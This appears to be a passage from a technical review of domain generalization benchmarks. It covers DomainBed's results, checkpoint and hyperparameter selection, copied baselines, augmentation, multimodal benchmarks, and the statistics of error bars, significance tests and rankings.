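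*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) estimates how much accuracy validation misses by comparing the checkpoint with the best training-domain accuracy to the one from the same run with the best test-domain accuracy (the oracle). In one comparison, validation captured about 53% of the oracle's gain in one test setting and 26% in another. One network was 1.0 point below ERM with ordinary validation and 2.8 points above it with the oracle. The oracle results probably overstate what a better selection rule could achieve, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck.

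Liu and colleagues tried to choose better checkpoints without using the test domain. Their rule keeps every checkpoint whose accuracy on validation images from the training domains is within half a percentage point of the best, then picks the one with the most reliable probabilities on those images. Reliability here combines the probability a model assigns to the correct label with its calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. They developed the rule on PACS and tested it on 360 runs with Office-Home and Terra Incognita, using ERM and four other methods.

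Average test accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so the rule may not improve accuracy. The probabilities became more reliable on average, and all three measures improved by more than their intervals. Including the PACS runs, about one run in seven lost at least a point of test accuracy.

The accuracy limit was essential because without it, choosing by calibration picked the untrained network in about 95% of the Office-Home runs, with a test accuracy of around 2%. An untrained network is well calibrated because it gives each of the 65 classes a probability of about 1.5% and is right about that often.

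Zaveri tested whether leave-one-domain-out scores can improve the choice of hyperparameters. He first measured the test accuracy of 64 configurations for every test domain in VLCS and Office-Home, and used the results to design a rule. The rule keeps the 16 configurations with the best training-domain validation, then picks the one with the highest value of

$$R(c) = \bar{A}(c) - \text{SD}(c)$$

where $\bar{A}(c)$ is the average accuracy of configuration $c$ on the training domains left out in turn, and $\text{SD}(c)$ is the standard deviation between those domains. It therefore favours settings that do well on all of them. Zaveri then fixed the rule and tried it on two new datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, which shows the interiors of ten car models.

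The rule gained 0.44 points over plain training-domain validation on Terra Incognita and lost 0.25 on SVIRO. With the two datasets weighted equally, the average gain was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.69 to +0.96. The rule did better on five test domains and worse on nine. Some of the differences were large, including a gain of 2.7 points at camera L38 and a loss of 4.3 points on one car model. The networks were ResNet-18s with most layers frozen, trained for only 200 steps, so a full DomainBed run might give different results.

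## Shared code, network choice and copied baselines

Two papers can use the same images, splits and selection rule and still report different scores for ERM because their code differs. The network, the image augmentation, the number of training steps and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) all affect accuracy. Domain generalisation papers used to differ widely in these settings, yet they compared their results with numbers from other papers. DomainBed was an attempt to run every method in one codebase.

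### What DomainBed fixes and what it leaves open

The first version of the study covered nine methods and required training 45,900 networks. The conference version covered fourteen methods and 58,000 models, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it from a single script at a stated commit. On the natural-image datasets, every method gets the same pretrained ResNet-50, the same augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and the same number of random configurations.

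With training-domain validation, CORAL averages 67.5 over the seven datasets, SagNet 67.2, Mixup and MLDG 66.7, and ERM 66.6. The other nine methods score lower, down to 63.3 for MMD. These results are the basis for the often-repeated finding that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state it for all three ways of selecting hyperparameters, but in their own table CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation, averaging 65.0 to ERM's 63.2. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, though with three repetitions a real difference would have to be fairly large to show up. The finding also applies only to averages across datasets. On Office-Home alone, CORAL leads by 2.2 points with training-domain validation.

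Even with shared code, someone has to implement each method and decide which values of its own hyperparameters to search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that stronger implementations of some methods might beat ERM. They also call DomainBed a living project and refer readers to its latest version, so the name "DomainBed" without a commit doesn't identify a specific version of the code.

A tie with ERM can also be hard to interpret, because many methods contain ERM as a special case. They minimise something like

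$$L(f) = L_{\text{ERM}}(f) + \lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty, such as the distance between the average features of two domains, and $\lambda$ is its weight. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM. If such a method ties with ERM, the penalty may be useless, or the search may have picked a $\lambda$ so small that the penalty hardly mattered.

A method can score below ERM even if it includes ERM as a special case. On DomainNet, MMD scores 23.4 and ERM 40.9. MMD's standard error is 9.5, about what two repetitions near 33 and one near 4 would give. So the hyperparameter search can miss the settings that behave like ERM, especially if the range for $\lambda$ doesn't extend close to zero.

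### Why ERM did so well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM with the best results in earlier papers. This comparison changed between the two versions of the study.

| Dataset | Best published, first version | ERM, first version | Best published, conference version | ERM, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
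| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Average | 80.8 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.9 |

In the first version, ERM beats the best published results on all four datasets, by 1.4 points on average. By the conference version, RSC had been published with 87.8 on PACS, and ERM's average lead fell to 0.3 points. Most of that lead comes from Rotated MNIST, where ERM trained on far more digits than the method it beat. On the three natural-image datasets the lead is 0.1 points, so "ERM matches the best published results" would be a fair summary of the later table.

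Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that ERM also had a larger network than some of its competitors. To measure how much this helped, they trained ERM with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, each with and without augmentation.

| Network | Augmentation | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 57.4 |
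| ResNet-18 | yes | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |

The larger network adds about 5.2 points and augmentation about 0.7. The paper gives 3.7 and 0.5 because its averages include the two MNIST datasets, where neither the network nor the augmentation changed. With a ResNet-18, ERM would have been level with the best published result on VLCS and clearly behind on PACS and Office-Home. The larger network therefore brought ERM up to the published results. It can't explain the ties between methods within DomainBed, because they all use a ResNet-50 on these datasets.

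Augmentation raises accuracy mainly on Terra Incognita, by almost five points with either network, and slightly lowers it on Office-Home and DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the ImageNet pretraining already used augmentation, so the networks may have already gained some of its benefit. They suspect that an ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy in new domains depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet.

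They didn't run a similar test for tuning, but it seems to have mattered less than the network. Trying 100 configurations instead of 20 didn't improve ERM on PACS with training-domain validation. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, which used separate code and a fixed learning rate, got 78.5 on PACS and 63.3 on Office-Home with a ResNet-18. DomainBed's tuned ResNet-18 scored about a point higher on PACS and two to three points lower on Office-Home. The two studies also differ in their splits and training length, so this is only a rough check.

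### Augmentation that erases a method's lead

The modest effect of DomainBed's augmentation doesn't mean that augmentation is unimportant. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* tested a much stronger kind, which redraws one training image in the style of another. A network called AdaIN turns both images into features, then gives the features of the first image, $f_c$, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the features of the second, $f_s$:

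$$f_{cs} = \sigma(f_s)\,\frac{f_c - \mu(f_c)}{\sigma(f_c)} + \mu(f_s)$$

A decoder turns the result back into an image. A photo of a horse can take on the colours and brushwork of a painting while keeping the label "horse". The style always comes from another image in the training domains, so the procedure needs no test data.

The study then gave the same stylised images to ERM, MMLD and three other published methods, Rotation, Epi-FCR and DDAIG. Rotation adds a side task in which the network learns to recognise how far an image has been turned. Epi-FCR trains parts of the network alongside counterparts that are badly suited to the current domain. DDAIG learns to alter images so that a domain classifier misidentifies their domain.

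| Method | PACS, ResNet-18: usual / stylised | PACS, AlexNet: usual / stylised | Office-Home, ResNet-18: usual / stylised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.5 / 84.3 | 71.8 / 77.3 | 63.3 / 64.8 |
| Rotation | 80.6 / 83.8 | 72.4 / 77.6 | 62.6 / 63.9 |
| MMLD | 81.8 / 82.7 | 74.4 / 76.3 | 63.8 / 64.5 |
| Epi-FCR | 81.5 / 82.2 | 72.0 / 72.5 | 60.4 / 60.2 |
| DDAIG | 79.7 / 83.6 | 68.9 / 74.8 | 63.6 / 64.3 |

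All four methods beat ERM on PACS by 1.2 to 3.3 points when a ResNet-18 is trained with the usual crops and flips, but all four fall behind it when stylised images are used. With those images, the only method in the table that still beats ERM is Rotation, by 0.3 points with AlexNet. Stylised augmentation also improved ERM's accuracy more than any of the four methods did, raising a ResNet-18 to within about a point of the ResNet-50 in DomainBed.

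Most of this gain comes from sketches, where accuracy rises from 67.0% to 81.6%. Accuracy on photos falls by almost a point. On Office-Home the gain is only 1.4 points, and the study stylised 10% of the images there, compared with 90% for the ResNet-18 on PACS.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the published methods, because the study kept the training settings from their original papers, which had been chosen for ordinary images. Epi-FCR received stylised images only in its last training stage, because mixing the domains earlier could have disrupted it. Retuning might make up some of the difference. But the result is still a problem for any paper that adds augmentation to its own method and compares it with ERM trained without augmentation. Such a paper needs to train ERM on the same images to separate the effect of the method from that of the augmentation.

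### When the baseline comes from another paper

Rerunning every method takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often copy the older rows of their results table. This is reasonable if the new method runs under the same conditions. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, show how difficult that is to ensure. They propose an optimiser, GENIE, and compare it with the standard optimisers SGD, Adam (the usual choice for ERM) and SAM, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Their paper combines scores copied from DomainBed and from a 2023 paper on another optimiser with scores from their own runs.

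| Ordinary training with | Origin of the score | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | copied from DomainBed | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 |
| Adam | copied from the 2023 paper | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 |
| Adam | own run, 5,000 steps | 84.2 | 77.0 | 63.6 |
| SGD | copied from the 2023 paper | 79.9 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
| SGD | own run, 5,000 steps | 69.8 | 76.7 | 51.3 |
| SAM | copied from the 2023 paper | 85.3 | 78.2 | 68.0 |
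| SAM | own run, 5,000 steps | 82.4 | 79.4 | 69.4 |

GENIE scores about 70 on Office-Home. Its lead over SGD there is 1.2 points in the table with copied scores and 18.7 in the table with the team's own runs. SGD is sensitive to the learning rate, so a poor setting may explain its 51.3. In this case the copied score is the fairer baseline, and relying on it makes GENIE look less impressive. (In their text, Cho and colleagues give relative gains. The "5.69%" by which GENIE beats Adam over five datasets is 3.6 percentage points.)

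Results also depend on the number of training steps. On Office-Home, GENIE leads SAM by 70.0 to 69.4 at 5,000 steps but trails it by 69.1 to 70.0 at 15,000. On PACS, its lead over Adam shrinks from 4.2 points at 5,000 steps to 1.0 at 10,000. GENIE learns faster, which is useful in itself, but researchers can't distinguish faster learning from better generalisation using a benchmark with a fixed number of steps.

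A copied score is more misleading in an ablation study. Cho and colleagues remove the parts of GENIE one at a time on PACS. The row without any of them has the same four domain scores as the Adam row copied from the 2023 paper, including 72.7 on sketches. In their own run, Adam got 76.6 on sketches. The full method gets 81.6, a gain of 8.9 points over the copied score but 5.0 over their own run.

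The same thing seems to have happened in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*. Its table contains all fourteen of DomainBed's original methods, with scores within a tenth of a point of those from 2021. New runs would be unlikely to agree that closely, since DomainBed's own repetitions vary by several tenths. The ablation study on VLCS starts from an ERM baseline that scores 77.5 on average and 64.3 on the worst domain, exactly as in DomainBed. With the paper's alignment loss added, the average is 79.6. The 2.1-point difference may come partly from the loss and partly from five years of changes in code and settings between the two rows.

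Copying can also introduce errors. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* lists DomainBed's ERM at 73.5 on VLCS, but the original figure is 77.5. The average in the same row, 63.3, is correct only if the VLCS score is 77.5, so 73.5 is almost certainly a typing mistake. The paper's own method scores 76.4 on VLCS, so the mistake makes it look 2.9 points better than ERM when it is actually 1.1 points worse.

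One of Cho and colleagues' tables suggests how much scores vary by chance. It covers training on a single domain, where CORAL has no second domain to align with and so reduces to ordinary training. The rows for Adam with and without CORAL are therefore identical. The two rows for GENIE should differ only by chance, yet they are up to 2.2 points apart, which is more than many of the leads that papers report.

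### Different recipes under the DomainBed name

A paper that states it follows DomainBed may still use different settings. The table compares the DomainBed study with two later papers that use its protocol, and with *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, which doesn't.

| | DomainBed | Cho and colleagues | *Robust Domain Generalization* | *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
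| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet, ResNet-18 |
| Optimiser | Adam | GENIE | Adam | SGD with momentum |
| Training steps | 5,000 | 5,000, or 15,000 on DomainNet | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Learning rate | searched, $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3.5}$ | searched, $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ | searched, $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ | fixed at $10^{-3}$ |

Some of these differences are necessary, since a new optimiser may need a different learning rate, but others are easy to miss. *Robust Domain Generalization* describes its learning rates as the standard DomainBed range, but their upper limit is about three times DomainBed's. It also gives 20 to 50 as the typical number of configurations per method, whereas DomainBed tries 20.

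Training length matters most on DomainNet, the largest dataset. DomainBed's ERM scores 40.9 there, while the Adam row that Cho and colleagues copied, and describe as following the same protocol as theirs, has 43.0. Longer training probably explains at least part of the difference. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, the new method beats the copied ERM by 3.6 points on DomainNet. If the new method also trained for 15,000 steps, a fairer comparison would use an ERM score of about 43, which would reduce its lead to about 1.5 points.

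A gain over a copied baseline can still be real, as with the weight-averaging method SWAD. In the same paper, SWAD averages 66.9 over five datasets, 3.6 points more than the ERM result copied from DomainBed. When Yu and colleagues ran both methods in a single set-up, on a slightly different selection of datasets, SWAD was still 3.3 points ahead.

### Copies of the datasets

DomainBed includes scripts that download the datasets. If a link stops working, users have to find the files elsewhere, and a copy may lack some images or have different folder names. Either difference can change the random splits.

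Comparing published image counts is the easiest way to check whether papers used the same copy of a dataset, and in recent papers the counts mostly agree. Cho and colleagues give 15,588 images for Office-Home and 586,575 for DomainNet, the same as in DomainBed. *Robust Domain Generalization* also gives 15,588 for Office-Home, but only "approx. 0.6 million" for DomainNet, which could still describe a copy missing more than 36,000 images.

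Matching image counts are limited evidence that two papers used the same data, because researchers can copy a dataset's description as easily as a baseline. The count also stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses the images. A checksum, a short code computed from the contents of the files, would detect both problems, and a benchmark's software could print it at the start of every run.

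### Repeating the exercise with video, sound and other signals

Dong and colleagues built MMDG-Bench as a multimodal counterpart to DomainBed, which covers images. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They ran each method with its default settings and ten random configurations, used training-domain validation to pick the best of these, and retrained it with two more random seeds.

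EPIC-Kitchens has eight actions filmed in three kitchens, and HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Both provide video, audio and optical flow, which records the motion between frames. The other tasks are to diagnose faults in electric motors from vibration and sound and judge whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. The table includes MOOSA, a method that adds side tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another. The last column gives results for a model trained on the target domain.

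| Task and inputs | ERM | MOOSA | Best method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens: video, audio | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Kitchens: video, flow | 62.9 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| Kitchens: audio, flow | 57.3 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 69.2 |
| Kitchens: all three | 63.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| HAC: video, audio | 68.9 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| HAC: video, flow | 68.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
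| HAC: audio, flow | 55.6 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 80.3 |
| HAC: all three | 67.9 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Motors: vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment: video, audio, text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues' conclusion that specialised methods offer only "marginal" improvements over ERM fits the sentiment task but not the rest of the table. The best method gains 4.3 to 5.6 points on the kitchen data and 8.3 on the motor data. Picking the best method separately for each row exaggerates the gains, but MOOSA alone beats ERM in all ten rows, by 3.5 points on average. CMRF and JAT also beat ERM in every row. DomainBed's negative result therefore doesn't simply carry over to multimodal data.

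The main results call for caution because they come without error bars and eight of the ten rows reuse the same two datasets. Some of the gains may also have little to do with domains. A network with several inputs can learn to rely on the easiest one and neglect the others, and Dong and colleagues consider this competition between inputs a key bottleneck. A method that makes the network use all its inputs would improve on ERM even without a change of domain. Comparing the methods' accuracy on held-out data from the training domains would help to separate this effect from better generalisation to new domains.

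The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of method. On the kitchen data, replacing audio with optical flow raises ERM's score by 3.1 points. Adding inputs doesn't always help. On HAC, MOOSA scores 71.3 with video and flow, but 70.2 when audio is added. Scores on clean data also don't show which method works best on degraded data. When Dong and colleagues blurred the HAC videos, accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points, and the method ranked second on clean data dropped to seventh.

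Pretraining has an even larger effect on HAC, where the domains differ mainly in visual style. The largest of three CLIP models reaches 91.1% without any training on the task. This is 20 points above the best specialised method using video and audio, and close to the model trained on the target. In the kitchens, however, CLIP gets 33.0% and the best general-purpose model in the study, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, gets 39.7%, both below ERM's 59.8%.

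## Averages, error bars and rankings

DomainBed reduces a method's accuracies on 31 test domains to one number. It averages over the domains of each dataset, then over the datasets. For $K$ datasets, where dataset $k$ has $N_k$ domains and $A_{k,i}$ is the accuracy on domain $i$, the headline score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} A_{k,i}$$

The average gives every dataset a weight of one seventh, whatever its size or difficulty. DomainNet has 59 times as many images as PACS, so a PACS image counts, on average, 59 times as much as a DomainNet image.

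Equal weights don't give the datasets equal influence on the ranking, because the methods' scores differ far more on some datasets than on others. In the conference version's results with training-domain validation, the fourteen methods span 18.1 points on DomainNet, 6.4 on Terra Incognita and 0.6 on Rotated MNIST. A one-point gain in accuracy would also remove half of ERM's remaining errors on Rotated MNIST, but less than 2% of them on DomainNet. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for methods that reduce a network's reliance on texture, criticises DomainBed's "mean of means" for this reason and leaves the average column out of its own tables.

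### Leaving out one dataset

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim that ERM outperforms the best published methods. They support this with averages over four datasets, 81.9 for ERM and 81.6 for the published methods. The table shows the same comparison with each dataset left out in turn.

| Datasets | Best published | ERM | ERM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 81.6 | 81.9 | +0.3 |
| Without Rotated MNIST | 76.4 | 76.5 | +0.1 |
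| Without VLCS | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.2 |
| Without PACS | 79.5 | 80.7 | +1.1 |
| Without Office-Home | 87.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

So the sign of the result depends on VLCS. The 81.6 also combines scores from four different methods (DIVA on Rotated MNIST, G2DM on VLCS, RSC on PACS and DDAIG on Office-Home), which puts ERM at a disadvantage. RSC's published results on the three natural-image datasets average 75.5, a point below ERM's 76.5, though ERM had a larger network than some of its competitors.

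Group DRO, which gives more weight to the training domains with the largest errors, shows how much one dataset can contribute to a gap. In the first version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report these accuracies with training-domain validation:

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
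| Group DRO | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 61.8 |
| Difference | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −7.5 | −2.0 |

Without DomainNet, Group DRO trails by only 0.65 points. This evidence gives little reason to avoid Group DRO for a task that resembles VLCS or Terra Incognita.

On DomainNet, Group DRO probably does badly because it concentrates on infographics, which are hard to classify, whenever they are in the training data. In the conference version, it scores 12.9 points below ERM when tested on paintings and 10.9 below on clipart, but only 1.3 below on infographics, when the training data contains none.

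A single failed run can also drop a method far down the rankings. MMD averaged 39.4 on DomainNet in the first version and 23.4 in the conference version, where one repetition seems to have failed. With 39.4, its overall average would have been 65.6, level with VREx, instead of 63.3, which put it last.

None of this justifies deleting DomainNet or VLCS, because dropping datasets after seeing the results can produce several different rankings. But if removing one dataset changes a conclusion, that conclusion is only about that dataset.

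### Scores that can't separate the methods

On Rotated MNIST all fourteen methods score between 97.6 and 98.2. On the photo domain of PACS they score between 96.4 and 97.6, a gap of about 16 images out of 1,336. The sketch domain, where they range from 73.5 to 80.0, has far more influence on the PACS ranking. (Networks pretrained on web images have since brought most of PACS close to this kind of ceiling.)

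On Colored MNIST with training-domain validation, thirteen of the fourteen methods average between 51.4% and 52.1% accuracy. These averages are close to chance for two classes, but accuracy on the three domains is about 72%, 73% and 10%.

The exception is ARM, which adapts its predictions using a summary of the test images. It has the best average, 56.2%, mostly because it scores 82.0% on the +90% domain. A classifier using only shape could reach at most about 75% there, so ARM must be relying on colour, the behaviour this dataset was designed to expose. It still scores only 10.2% on the −90% domain.

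Datasets like these also shrink every lead in average accuracy. CORAL is 0.9 points ahead of ERM over all seven datasets, but the two methods tie on both MNIST datasets, and over the other five CORAL's lead is 1.3 points. The often-quoted finding that no method beats ERM by more than one point, at least with training-domain validation, therefore depends on including the MNIST datasets.

### What the error bars cover

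In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tables, the number after the ± is the standard error of the mean over three full repetitions. Each repetition includes the hyperparameter search, since a method might otherwise look better only because a single search happened to find good hyperparameters.

These error bars leave out the choice of domains and most of the sampling error in the test images. They are also standard errors for the average of three runs, so they understate how much single runs vary. Teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh recommend the standard deviation between runs for showing how far a future run will typically fall from the average, and warn that papers are sometimes unclear about which kind of error bar they report. With three runs, the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error. ERM's 46.1 ± 1.8 on Terra Incognita therefore implies a standard deviation of about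 3.1 points, so a single run could easily score 43 or 49.

Three results are also too few to estimate the spread well. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the estimate. ERM's standard error on Terra Incognita was 0.4 in the first version and 1.8 in the conference version.

### The smallest difference three repetitions can detect

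A t-test divides the difference between two methods by its standard error. At the 0.05 level, the difference counts as significant if a ratio at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time between two equally good methods. Suppose each method has three repetitions with standard deviation $s$. The threshold for the ratio is then 2.78, and the smallest significant difference is

$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}} \approx 2.3\,s$$

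The table applies this to the conference version. The typical standard error is the median over the fourteen methods, and $s$ is $\sqrt{3}$ times that.

| Dataset | Typical standard error | Smallest significant difference | Largest lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.3 (CORAL) |
| PACS | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.8 (SagNet) |
| Office-Home | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.2 (CORAL) |
| Terra Incognita | 1.00 | 3.9 | 2.5 (SagNet) |
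| DomainNet | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 (CORAL) |

Only the lead on Office-Home is statistically significant. A method with a true advantage of exactly 2.2 points on PACS would reach significance only about half the time, and it would need an advantage of about 2.9 points to do so 80% of the time. Detecting a one-point advantage 80% of the time would take roughly 16 repetitions of each method, or 1,280 trained models per method at DomainBed's 80 models per repetition.

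A paired test, which compares the two methods within each repetition, could do better because both methods use the same data splits. But with only three differences, its threshold rises to 4.30, so it helps only if the correlation between the two methods' results is about 0.6 or more.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no improvement over ERM is significant in a t-test at the 0.05 level. They must mean the overall averages, because ARM's lead on Colored MNIST is about 20 times its standard error. Even on the overall average, CORAL's lead is borderline. If the datasets' errors are independent, the 0.9-point lead has a standard error of about 0.32, and the ratio of 2.8 is roughly at the threshold for significance.

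However, CORAL is the best of thirteen methods compared with ERM, and the best of many is partly lucky. If all thirteen were exactly as good as ERM and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%$$

The tests share the same ERM results, so the true figure is somewhat lower. The simple Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests. This raises the threshold on a single dataset from 2.78 to about 6.0, so CORAL's lead on Office-Home, with a ratio of 5.2, no longer passes.

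The two versions of the study offer a rough replication. CORAL's overall lead was 0.2 points in the first and 0.9 in the second, so its size is poorly known. Yet the order of the nine methods in the first version hardly changed in the second, apart from MMD's collapse. CORAL came first both times, with Mixup, ERM and MLDG close behind, and IRM and Group DRO near the bottom. The ranking therefore contains more information than the lack of significant results suggests. (Some of the agreement could come from using the same implementations and search ranges twice.)

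### Comparing ranks

Kalischek and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks, so that a dataset with a wide spread of scores can't dominate. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow. For $n$ methods on $m$ datasets, with $R_i$ the average rank of method $i$, it uses

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12m}{n(n+1)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i^2 - \frac{n(n+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

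If this is large enough, the Nemenyi test compares pairs of methods and adjusts for the number of pairs. It divides the gap between two average ranks by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)}{6m}}$$

(The *BiasBed* paper prints $m$ and $n$ the wrong way round in this second formula.)

The same calculation works on DomainBed's five natural-image datasets. With training-domain validation, CORAL has an average rank of 1.9, SagNet 2.9, ERM 5.6 and Group DRO 12.0. The Friedman statistic is 31, well above the 22.4 needed at the 0.05 level, so the methods differ. In the Nemenyi test, two methods must be 8.9 ranks apart to differ significantly. CORAL and SagNet are significantly better than Group DRO, but CORAL's 3.7-rank lead over ERM is far too small to be significant.

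Five datasets are very few for a test of this kind. CORAL beats ERM on all five, but if each result were a coin toss, one of the two methods would win all five about 6% of the time.

Kalischek and colleagues trained eight methods ten times each on ImageNet and tested them on up to ten datasets, including silhouettes and line drawings. Using a Friedman test, they found clear differences among the methods. But on the datasets with a real shift from the training data, no method differed significantly from ERM. They stress that this doesn't prove the methods are equal.

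One of their results shows that ranks discard the size of the differences between methods. Training on images with randomised textures raised accuracy on edge drawings from 22.6% to 58.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos from 73.8% to 55.9%. Both changes are many times larger than the variation between runs, but the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference from ERM because the method wins on some datasets and loses on others. The gain of about 36 points on edge drawings would matter to a user who needs to classify line drawings.

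### Worst-domain accuracy

Average performance can rise while performance on the worst domain stays the same, as with ARM on Colored MNIST. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* uses that example and reports the mean, standard deviation and minimum over domains.

It also builds harder versions of PACS and VLCS. In the PACS version, the task is to classify images as "urban" (dog, guitar, house or person) or "non-urban". In the first domain, urban images are cartoons and non-urban images are paintings. The second domain reverses this, and the third contains photos. The VLCS version separates animate from inanimate classes and swaps SUN09 and LabelMe in the same way. TCRI is the paper's own method, shown here in one of its two variants.

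| Dataset | ERM: mean / worst | Group DRO: mean / worst | TCRI: mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 / 10.0 | 51.8 / 10.0 | 53.9 / 50.6 |
| Modified PACS | 57.2 / 31.2 | 58.5 / 37.7 | 63.4 / 62.3 |
| Modified VLCS | 55.9 / 37.9 | 57.6 / 37.6 | 51.9 / 49.6 |

On modified VLCS, Group DRO ranks first by mean accuracy and TCRI ranks first by worst-domain accuracy. But all three tasks have two classes, so random guessing would score about 50% in every domain. That would match TCRI's worst-domain accuracy on Colored MNIST and modified VLCS, with an equally low spread between domains. TCRI's worst-domain accuracy is better than chance on modified PACS, though its accuracy on photos there is 65.0%, compared with 97.6% for ERM. Worst-domain accuracy should therefore be reported with the mean and the score for random guessing.

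The table compares the different summaries using DomainBed's published results on the five natural-image datasets, with training-domain validation. The worst-domain column gives the average of each method's lowest domain scores, one from each dataset.

| Method | Mean, minus ERM's | Mean without DomainNet, minus ERM's | Worst domains, minus ERM's | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.7 | 1.9 |
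| SagNet | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.7 | 2.9 |
| Mixup | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 5.9 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| VREx | −1.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 7.4 |
| IRM | −1.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Group DRO | −2.6 | −1.3 | −0.8 | 12.0 |

CORAL and SagNet outperform ERM under every summary of the results, and Group DRO underperforms it. Mixup, VREx and IRM switch order with ERM or tie with it depending on the summary, so claims about their order deserve little trust.

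The worst-domain column is also the noisiest, because each entry depends on only a few individual domains. Almost half of CORAL's lead in that column comes from camera L46 in Terra Incognita, where CORAL scores 39.8 ± 2.9 and ERM scores 35.7 ± 3.9. Readers can check this when a paper publishes every domain's score, as DomainBed does, but they still can't use those scores to find groups of images within a domain on which the usual trend reverses.

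### Splitting the error into four parts

All these summaries describe how often a model fails, but not where in the network the failure arises. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) divide the error on an unseen domain into four parts. They treat the network as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier. After training, they freeze the features, fit new linear classifiers to them, and measure four error rates. The last column gives invented numbers for illustration.

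| Error rate | Classifier used on the features | Tested on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e'_0$ | the trained one | training domains | 2% |
| $e'_1$ | the best one for the test domain | test domain | 7% |
| $e'_2$ | the best single one for all domains together | test domain | 10% |
| $e'_3$ | the trained one | test domain | 25% |

The actual test error is $e'_3$, and it equals the sum

$$e'_3 = e'_0 + (e'_1 - e'_0) + (e'_2 - e'_1) + (e'_3 - e'_2)$$

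In the example, the four parts of the error are 2, 5, 3 and 15 points. The first is underfitting, which means the model hasn't learned the training domains. The second, test set inseparability, is large when the features don't separate the test classes. The third, misalignment, is large when the classes are separable in every domain but no single classifier works for all of them. The fourth measures how much worse the trained classifier is than one that would have worked in every domain. It accounts for most of the error here, so it would make sense to work on the classifier rather than the features.

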